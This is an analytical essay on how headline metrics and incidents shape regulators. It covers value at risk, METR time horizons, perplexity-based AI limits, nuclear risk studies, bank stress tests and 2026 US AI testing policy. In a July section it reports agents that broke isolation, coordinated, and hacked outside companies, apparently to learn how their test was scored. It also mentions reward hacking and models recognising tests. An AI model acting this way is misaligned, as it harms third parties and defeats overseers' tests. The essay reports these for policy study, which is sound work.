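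Porter thinks pressure from outside pushes a field to measure things. Professionals whom everyone trusts prefer to rely on their own judgement, and they turn to figures and fixed rules when powerful outsiders stop believing them. In one of Porter's cases, railways, electricity companies and rival agencies fought the US Army Corps of Engineers over its dams and flood defences, and the Corps responded with more and more detailed rules for comparing costs and benefits. The blog Surfing Complexity (2024) summarises the argument as saying that quantitative rigour is not a sign that a field has matured. The usual view is that a field starts to measure things as it becomes more scientific, and Apollo Research assumes something like this in its account of how a testing field matures.

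If Porter is right, AI was always likely to produce headline numbers, because few outsiders trust a developer's judgement about its own model. His argument also implies that people may accept a number because it looks impersonal, whether or not it measures the right thing, so acceptance would be poor evidence of quality. Banks relied on headline numbers on a large scale, and their executives had far more expertise at hand than most ministers do.

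### Value at risk

Value at risk is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed on a stated share of days. In an example from RCM Alternatives' *JPMorgan’s Gamble on Value at Risk*, a daily 5% value at risk of $10 million means a 95% chance that the firm will lose less than $10 million on any given day. Banks usually estimated the figure from past price movements.

JPMorgan developed value at risk in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to NC State, the bank's head, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted to compare the risks of different assets and understand the risk of the whole company. Currency traders and bond traders describe their risks in different terms, and value at risk expressed both in dollars. *An Unexpected Twist*, an account of the measure's origins, says that around 1990 risk managers were shifting their attention from extreme crises, such as the 1987 crash, to connections between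 firms and events that nobody understood. Mergers had made the large banks more complicated, and the problem was most acute at JPMorgan and Bankers Trust.

Porter's argument only partly fits this case. Weatherstone ran the bank, and he seems to have wanted the number because a chief executive can't follow every trading desk, however honest the traders are, rather than because of outsiders' distrust. The argument fits the next step better. In the 1990s bank regulators began to let large banks use their own value-at-risk models to work out how much capital to hold against trading losses, so banks and regulators, who had good reason to distrust each other, came to use the figure to settle that question.

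The great weakness of value at risk is that it leaves out the size of the worst losses. Suppose a trader sells insurance against an event that happens on one day in 100. The trader earns $50,000 on each of the other 99 days and loses $100 million on the hundredth. Because the trader loses money on only 1% of days, the 5% value at risk is zero. Over 100 typical days the bank takes in just under $5 million and loses $100 million, yet an executive who ranked desks by value at risk would put this one among the safest.

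Value at risk also underestimated how often banks would suffer large losses. McKinsey reports that in 2007–08 many banks lost more than their value at risk on over 30 days, when 3 to 5 such days would have been normal. (A bank using a 1% version should expect about five in 500 trading days.) Critics blamed the assumption that markets follow a normal distribution, in which very large movements almost never happen. Richard Bookstaber (2009), a risk specialist whose 2007 book had warned of a crisis caused by debt and derivatives, testified to Congress that firms could misuse the measure and that it captured the risk of a crisis poorly.

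Goldman Sachs had the same kind of number and did much better. It checked every day whether its profits and losses were consistent with its risk models. According to The New York Times (2009), Goldman's mortgage business lost money ten days in a row in December 2006. The amounts were small, but about 15 people, including risk managers and senior traders, met for three hours. They went through every position the firm held, looked at value at risk and other models, and talked about how the market "felt". Goldman then sold or hedged its mortgage securities, which The New York Times credits with sparing it the pain of summer 2007.

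Value at risk was useful to people who asked questions when a figure surprised them and could compare the figures with real results every evening. A minister cannot check the virology score this way, because it is supposed to help predict an event that nobody has seen and everyone hopes to prevent. A wrong score could therefore go unnoticed for years.

When a limit depends on the number, changing the model can make risk look lower, as JPMorgan itself later found. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, a teaching case, reports that very large derivative positions put the bank's Chief Investment Office over its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row in January 2012. On 30 January the office switched to a new model, which appeared to halve the figure. The bank soon found that staff had not implemented the new model properly, and went back to the old one. It later announced a $2 billion loss. Staff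 and managers had also disregarded several other limits that quarter, so a second number would not necessarily have prevented the loss.

### How long a task can a model do?

The AI figure most like value at risk is METR's time horizon, because it also reduces a complicated curve to a single point in familiar units. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits this curve to the results:

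p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task that belongs to a family of similar tasks, so four near-copies together count as two tasks.

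Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 0.6. On a four-hour task, the two logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter, which gives 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance falls to about 23%. A manager who hears "four-hour horizon" could easily miss that the model fails nearly a quarter of one-hour tasks. A manager who needs 80% success would have to limit the model to tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

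*The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that the measure was the main input to the AI 2027 forecast, a scenario of rapid AI progress that reached millions of people, including the US Vice President. Hours are easier to picture than benchmark scores, which probably explains much of the measure's reach and many of the misreadings.

In January 2026, METR published a list of cautions by one of the measure's main authors (METR, 2026). A four-hour horizon means that a model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people four hours, not that it can work alone for four hours. Models usually finish much faster than people. A company also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better. With the illustrative h and β above, the formula would put the 98% horizon at under three minutes. Even that estimate is shaky, because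 METR warns that its curve doesn't fit the top and bottom separately. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

Precision was another problem. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then new, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The measurement was too imprecise to show whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, partly because the test was running out of hard enough tasks. People who cite the "49 minutes" are quoting a detail that METR could not measure.

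The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The research group Epoch AI notes that applying the method to chess in the 1990s would have produced absurd predictions.

METR has more confidence in the trend. An error of a factor of two matters a great deal to someone choosing between two models, but very little when horizons have grown from seconds to hours. The January post put the long-run pace at one doubling every six to seven months. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the trend too, showing that anyone who knows a model's overall accuracy and the task lengths can recover the trend without knowing which tasks the model solved. That is a fair criticism of how much the hours add to a plain accuracy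 score, but it doesn't show that the progress is imaginary, because accuracy still had to rise.

Extrapolating the trend is riskier. METR notes that changing a single parameter in one forecasting model from the AI Futures Project can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer to anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate that parameter.

Naam compared such forecasts with what AI companies report about their own work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), and found real performance far behind the projections. The best data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, the company's agents succeeded alone on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Putting the midpoint of each range into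 METR's formula gives a time horizon of a little over two hours.

That is shorter than METR's central figure for Claude Opus 4.5 from many months earlier, but within its range. The two figures cover different companies' models and different tasks, and the lengths of OpenAI's tasks are estimates. Success also varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so even one company's research has no single horizon. Progress is still rapid on either measure, since success on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in about seven months. Naam's criticism applies mainly to people who use a horizon measured on tidy tasks to forecast performance on untidy ones.

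METR has since changed the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled their 20 November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which is a good summary of where the measure stands. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

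An official can still use the time horizon to see how fast AI is improving at software work that a computer can check. To decide whether a model can replace an analyst, the official would need to know how well it does an analyst's work.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

Time horizons were meant to make progress easy to understand. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that almost nobody outside the field understands, and suggested using it to set limits on AI development.

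Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, a tester averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then takes the exponential of that average. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers often report the average before taking the exponential, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

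In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the figures the company tracks internally for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. The third column converts the figures to ordinary perplexity, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
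|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A model OpenAI gave open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Models in the next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Transformative abilities not yet known |

The typical probability on the correct token rose from about 37% in the first row to about 47% in the third. A minister shown only those percentages would be unlikely to guess that the first belongs to the original ChatGPT and the second to a model that makes important discoveries in mathematics. Experts could not have guessed either, since Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

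Pachocki sees this as a reason to use the measure. Benchmarks test abilities that somebody has already thought of, and models outgrow them within a few years. Developers have tracked perplexity since long before GPT-4, and a fall in it can be an early sign of new abilities before anyone knows what to test for. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A possible milestone for this is a successor to the systems that now monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, also supports combining perplexity with other evaluations.

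The plan is still vague. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it.

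Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool, and raised three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The most important is that a model's abilities depend heavily on what happens after pretraining, especially reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks well. This later training can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same.

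*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

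A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's chart, on which pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An official who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

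Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, describes the worry that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining behaved somewhat better. Automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on pretraining might therefore favour less safe models. Kaplan concedes that this evidence is hard to interpret, because models have become better at recognising tests.

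Comparisons between companies are harder still. A developer whose system cuts words into smaller pieces will usually report a lower perplexity per token, since each piece is easier to guess. OpenAI measures its models on its own private code, so nobody outside can repeat the calculation. JPMorgan's investment office got under its limit by changing the model that produced the number, and an AI developer near a limit could do something similar, even without meaning to cheat. Any agreement would need to specify the text and the method in advance and give an outsider enough access to check both.

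Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than they appear to. Pachocki acknowledged in the original proposal that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity, and that companies' figures are hard to compare. Kaplan wants developers to share loss data, and would also measure capability after all training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded outside auditors would verify the results. Kaplan has the stronger case against a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI did not propose one. Because loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability, a low figure could still trigger closer testing, though a high one should not reassure anyone.

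### The same index score, different work

The capability measure Kaplan suggests adding also has a problem. Epoch AI, which produces the public version of the index, exposed this problem by testing models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) set out to avoid the usual faults of benchmarks, such as tasks chosen because they are easy to grade and models trained for the test.

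Epoch's alternative tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to gather background information, use tools and handle the usual complications, and Epoch judges the output by the standard it expects of an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the October version covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%, although GPT-6 Astra ranked higher on the index.

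In November the mismatch was reversed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested the top two models on the index, which had roughly equal scores. On tasks from Epoch's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. Neither model met the employee standard on any task.

An executive choosing between the two would have learned nothing from the index but a lot from the real-work test, provided that the company's work resembled Epoch's, which a hospital's does not. Hand grading also involves judgement, and with so few tasks the 17-point gap has a wide margin of error, for the same reason that 62% and 58% on a 200-question benchmark are hard to tell apart. The result is stronger evidence that the index leaves something out than that Fable 5.2 does better work. A company about to spend a lot of money could copy the method, using a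 dozen of its own tasks and staff who know what good work looks like.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Evaluators could prevent some of these misreadings by printing the range beside the number. Many experts hesitate because they fear people will stop listening if they admit doubt. If Porter is right, the fear is understandable, since an institution that adopted numbers because outsiders distrusted its judgement will be reluctant to admit how much judgement went into them.

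Experiments suggest that disclosing uncertainty reduces trust only slightly, at least among the general public. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and co-authors, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some people read a plain figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration. Others read the same figure with a numerical range, such as "between 3.7% and 4.1%", or with a statement that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

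The effect on trust also depends on the kind of uncertainty. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on public communication of science and found that technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error, tended to raise trust or make no difference, while disagreement among experts tended to lower it. AI evaluations often involve both. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 is technical uncertainty, while the disagreement among Anthropic's chemistry experts over Mythos 5.1 is more likely to lower a minister's trust. Leaving out that disagreement would still hide something the minister ought to know.

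These experiments mostly measured what members of the public thought of a number, and an official who must defend a decision may be less forgiving. People can also tolerate a margin of error without using it. The aid officials and researchers in Vivalt and Coville's study saw the margins but paid too little attention to them. Adding a range in brackets may therefore do an evaluator almost no harm, but readers may still remember only the number in front of it.

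Using the range as the headline would probably help. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.5 could have read: "On software tasks with a clear right answer, this model succeeds half the time at work that takes a skilled person somewhere between two and 20 hours." A minister would find that harder to repeat in a speech than "4 hours 49 minutes", but would be much less likely to misunderstand it.

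## Do test results or alarming events bring governments round?

An official can understand a test result and still do nothing until something alarming happens. If governments usually behave like this, evaluators would gain more from preparing for the next accident than from making their numbers clearer. Nuclear and bank regulators both faced an alarming event and a new kind of test within a few years, and their records show fairly well how the event and the test each influenced them. The US government's change of mind about AI testing in 2026 is harder to explain because officials made most of the decisions in private.

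### The reactor study

Until the 1970s, US officials could estimate how bad a reactor accident might be, but not how likely it was. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1957 Atomic Energy Commission report that set out a catastrophic worst case. Some experts refused to estimate its probability, because doing so would suggest that anyone could know it. In 1965 the commission prepared an update and found that larger reactors made the worst case worse. A contractor then put the odds of a catastrophe between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. Officials thought this impossibly optimistic, and they never published the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, they refused but promised a new study.

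Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led that study from 1972. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975, published it that October. Rasmussen's team started from something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and asked of each safety system in turn whether it would work or fail. Each path through those forks is an accident sequence, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it. Suppose, in round numbers, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and that the containment building then fails one time in ten:

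10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ a year

That is one release of radioactivity in a million years of operation. Commercial reactors of this type had run for only about 200 years in total, too short a time to get such a figure by counting accidents. Few of the safety systems had ever failed outright either, so the team broke each one down into pumps, valves and human mistakes for which industry had records. They added the probabilities where either of two faults would disable a system and multiplied them where both had to happen.

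Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If a single botched repair disables both the cooling and the containment one time in 100, the last factor drops out and the answer becomes 10⁻⁵, ten times as high. The team worked hard to find such shared causes but could not prove that it had found them all.

Adding up the sequences gave an estimate of about one core melt every 20,000 years for each reactor, or a one-in-200 chance of a melt each year with 100 reactors running. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The executive summary included a more memorable comparison, that 100 reactors were no more likely than a meteor to kill 1,000 Americans in a given year. In its press release, the NRC called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

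Congressman Morris Udall thought the summary misleading and asked for an independent review. The NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, who reported in September 1978. They praised the method as the best available. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the margins of error were much too narrow. They were also sure that the summary would give readers more confidence than the study justified. On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting these findings. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It told staff not to base any decision mainly on the study's probabilities, but let them keep using the probabilities to compare designs.

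The same statement supported wider use of the method, but few people seem to have noticed. The New York Times reported that the agency had revoked its support for the study, and a senior official later recalled "a chilling effect on the staff". But in the three years before the statement, the study had mostly been used symbolically. A staff survey from December 1978, circulated by the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979), who is not the physicist, found many documents that mentioned the study but only a few licensing matters in which it had played a substantive part.

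### Three Mile Island and after

On 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and a relief valve stuck open. Operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as large contributors to the risk, when most safety work concentrated on big pipe breaks. They had not foreseen this exact sequence, and they had studied a plant of a different design, but inquiries into the accident called for more of this kind of analysis. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, writes in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the method was "dead" for only two months.

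The accident did not support the study's headline number. By the study's figures, 100 reactors would have had less than a 2% chance of melting a core in the three and a half years between publication and the accident, and fewer than 100 were running. One accident can't show that the estimate was too low, and Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel, judged decades later that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". Still, what came back into favour was the study's method for finding out which failures matter most, which the reviewers had praised.

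The NRC took much longer to act on another of the study's findings. The team had also identified a total loss of electric power at a plant as an important danger, but Three Mile Island did not illustrate it, and the NRC did not make a rule about it until 1988. This is only one comparison, and the rule may have been harder to write, but it suggests that regulators can be slow to act on a sound result without an accident to prompt them.

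By 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing risk assessment as important for licensing, judging new designs and deciding what to inspect. The commission adopted an overall policy in *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), which said that staff should use the method more in all regulatory work, as far as the NRC thought the state of the methods and data allowed, and alongside the older approach of designing against a fixed list of accidents. The status report *Nuclear Regulatory Commission probabilistic risk assessment implementation program* attributes this wider use to better methods and years of experience with limited applications. The policy came sixteen years after the accident, so the accident can't be the whole explanation.

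Officials did not have both a working method and pressure to use it until after March 1979. In 1965 they were under political pressure but had no method that worked, and they shelved their report. They had a method by early 1979, but with little pressure to use it, staff shied away from it. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that the happy ending has given such histories a "narrative of inevitability".

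### Why people believed the 2009 stress tests

US bank regulators began their test in February 2009, when the financial crisis was already well under way and investors could not tell which banks would survive it. Ross, Rhee and Metrick (2015), in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C*, explain that the Treasury needed to convince the public that banks could withstand even a very bad recession. Bernanke (2009) told a conference that May, in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, that regulators had examined the 19 largest bank holding companies at the same time. They estimated how much each would lose in an economy worse than forecasters expected, and whether it would have enough capital left.

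On 7 May they published the results bank by bank. Ten of the 19 banks needed more capital, about $75 billion in total. Daily Kos' *Stress test pdf* lists shortfalls of $33.9 billion at Bank of America and $13.7 billion at Wells Fargo, and none at JPMorgan Chase or Goldman Sachs. Treasury secretary Geithner (2009) said in *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program* that the results would give people and markets the transparency to judge the banks for themselves.

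Critics had called the test too lenient, and the regulators had an obvious motive for leniency, because bad news could have made the panic worse. Naming ten banks that were short of money was a good answer to the critics, since officials who only wanted to calm people were unlikely to announce that the country's best-known banks were in that position. Investors could also compare each bank's figure with what they already knew about it, which they couldn't have done with an industry-wide total.

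Regulators could be this frank because public money was available to banks that fell short. Federal Financial Analytics, an advisory firm, noted at the time that such a bank could get capital from the Treasury, through a new programme or by converting the government's existing stake into ordinary shares. Without that promise, publishing a shortfall of $33.9 billion might have started a run on the bank. Knowing this, investors would have suspected regulators of hiding the worst cases.

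Some bank shares rose that week, according to a Wall Street Journal headline archived by the news site beSpacific. But the government published the results and offered the money at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the renewed confidence came from the test. If investors mainly trusted the Treasury's money, a much worse test might have calmed them just as well. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Committee Releases Study on Capital Regulation* recommends publishing individual banks' results during a crisis but only combined results in normal years.

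### The US government's turn on AI testing

The table separates three possible influences on the government at each step. A blank means the public record contains nothing of that kind.

| Step | Measured result | Advice from someone trusted | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: repeal of testing duties | | | |
| April 2026: talks about Mythos | Cyber tests by Anthropic and the UK institute | Treasury secretary to chief of staff | |
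| 5 May: new CAISI agreements | Probably the same tests | | |
| 21 May: president puts off an order | | Calls from technology leaders | |
| 2 June: narrower order | Probably the same tests | Probably the same calls | |
| June: export controls on Anthropic | CAISI's tests, with little apparent effect | Amazon's concerns, taken to the Treasury secretary | |
| August: framework, kept private | | | Intrusions in July |

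The first row is empty because the cause was an election. In 2023, President Biden ordered AI companies to test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked that order. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) described the old requirements as "unnecessarily burdensome". No test had shown in the meantime that models were safe. In Paris that February, Vice President Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

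Officials renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, and people expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI. However, it kept evaluating models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts, and published an assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also kept its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

### April 2026: Mythos reaches the finance ministries

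Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release. The alarm was based on unusually concrete test results. The model found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote a working attack at the first attempt more than 83% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The UK AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had assessed before.

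A software company can check a reported flaw in its own product within hours, and JPMorgan, Apple and Microsoft were among the organisations with access to Mythos. Decision-makers could therefore ask a bank instead of relying on Anthropic's word, or even the UK institute's. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said publicly that Mythos revealed many more vulnerabilities.

The result still needed an advocate in government, because Anthropic had poor standing in Washington. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to drop limits on military use of its models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the danger to the financial sector with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who does not usually handle AI policy and was receptive. Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,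 on 17 April. The president said afterwards that he had "no idea" about the meeting.

In April a test result for Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed the White House, which heard about it from a person it trusted. No known attack had used the model. The government's sudden interest also came partly from wanting to use Mythos. The Treasury wanted it to look for flaws in its own systems, and Platformer reports that the National Security Agency was using it on Microsoft's products.

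Financial officials elsewhere reacted at least as fast. On 15 April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named Mythos as a cybersecurity risk in a speech at Columbia University. A Bank-run group for financial emergencies was arranging a briefing for the heads of the UK's eight largest banks, with officials from the Treasury, the financial regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the model an "unknown unknown" at International Monetary Fund meetings.

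The British response was more specific than the Canadian one. Britain had its own institute's assessment of the model and a standing group with the right people in it, so officials could convene the banks in days. But we can't infer much about what Canada's government did afterwards from a remark at a meeting, and Canada has an AI safety institute too, so the comparison is only suggestive. In all three countries, the people who spoke up early ran finance ministries or a central bank. Since 2009 such officials have been used to acting on losses that haven't happened yet, which may have made them readier than most to take a test result seriously.

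### May: agreements and an argument about drugs

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

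Mythos probably explains why the White House allowed the agreements, or hurried them, better than it explains why CAISI wanted them. Axios treated the agreements as a sharp change of course, but the talks may have started earlier, since four weeks is quick for negotiating with three large companies. The announcement doesn't give Mythos as a reason.

Even that permission looked uncertain. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* reports that within days CAISI's staff had orders to take the announcement off the web, with no explanation. Officials were also fighting over whether the Commerce Department or the security agencies should be responsible for testing.

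The most public dispute was about approval before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a process for future AI models "just like an FDA drug". Approval like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) would have put the burden of proof on developers, as Alfour wants. Wiles and David Sacks quickly played the idea down, and Hassett later said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

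Sacks expected Chinese models to have similar hacking abilities within about six months, whatever American companies did, and concluded that the government should use that time to strengthen its defences. This is a strong argument against relying on approval alone, but a weaker one against testing, because the government would still need to know which defences to strengthen first, and testing the most advanced models is a good way to find out.

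The president was due to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. No new test had made Mythos look safer, but people the White House trusted helped to slow it down, as another trusted person had helped to persuade it in April.

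### The June order and the export controls

The president signed a narrower order on 2 June. It allows developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and that both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. Even the full 30 days contain only about 21 working days, just above the 20 that outside evaluators say a proper assessment often needs, and a developer can offer less.

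The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency and NIST among the agencies with 60 days to work out the details. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, give the deadline as 1 August. They also describe measures Sacks could have asked for, such as giving state and local authorities better AI tools for defence.

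The order's scope closely follows what testers had measured that spring. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, agencies must develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models the framework covers. A model that could help someone grow a virus but was mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the framework. Evaluators had listed biology as a concern for years, but a result about cyber capabilities frightened the Treasury.

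Later in June the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Mythos and Fable models. The government's own testers seem to have had little influence on the decision. It was based mostly on a conversation in which Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models with Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing but whom companies trusted. Axios describes the result as in effect a licensing regime, although an order issued weeks earlier had forbidden compulsory licensing.

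### July: the agents that got out

The government faced a real incident in July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Anthropic then confirmed three intrusions by its own models into other organisations. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been looking for information on how the test was scored.

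As far as outsiders can see, the weeks after this didn't bring the largest change of the year, which is evidence against the idea that governments respond mainly to accidents. The June order had already made the framework voluntary and set its deadline, and officials kept to both. Companies were also already showing models to the government early. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials had worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

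The intrusions may have influenced governments more slowly. The companies' September pledge on outside evaluators and the October guidance on AI incidents, both voluntary, came afterwards. Three Mile Island took years to change regulators' daily work, so five months is too soon to conclude that the July intrusions had no effect. They also did little damage compared with a wrecked reactor, and because the agents were being tested, an unworried official could describe them as a laboratory accident.

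### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, which left allied governments unsure whether they might count as trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

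Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, which Axios expected to cover matters such as confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. A government can publish who must hand over what, and when, without revealing the test questions.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials still declined to produce key documents. Those documents might show whether the July intrusions changed the draft, which nobody outside the government can now judge.

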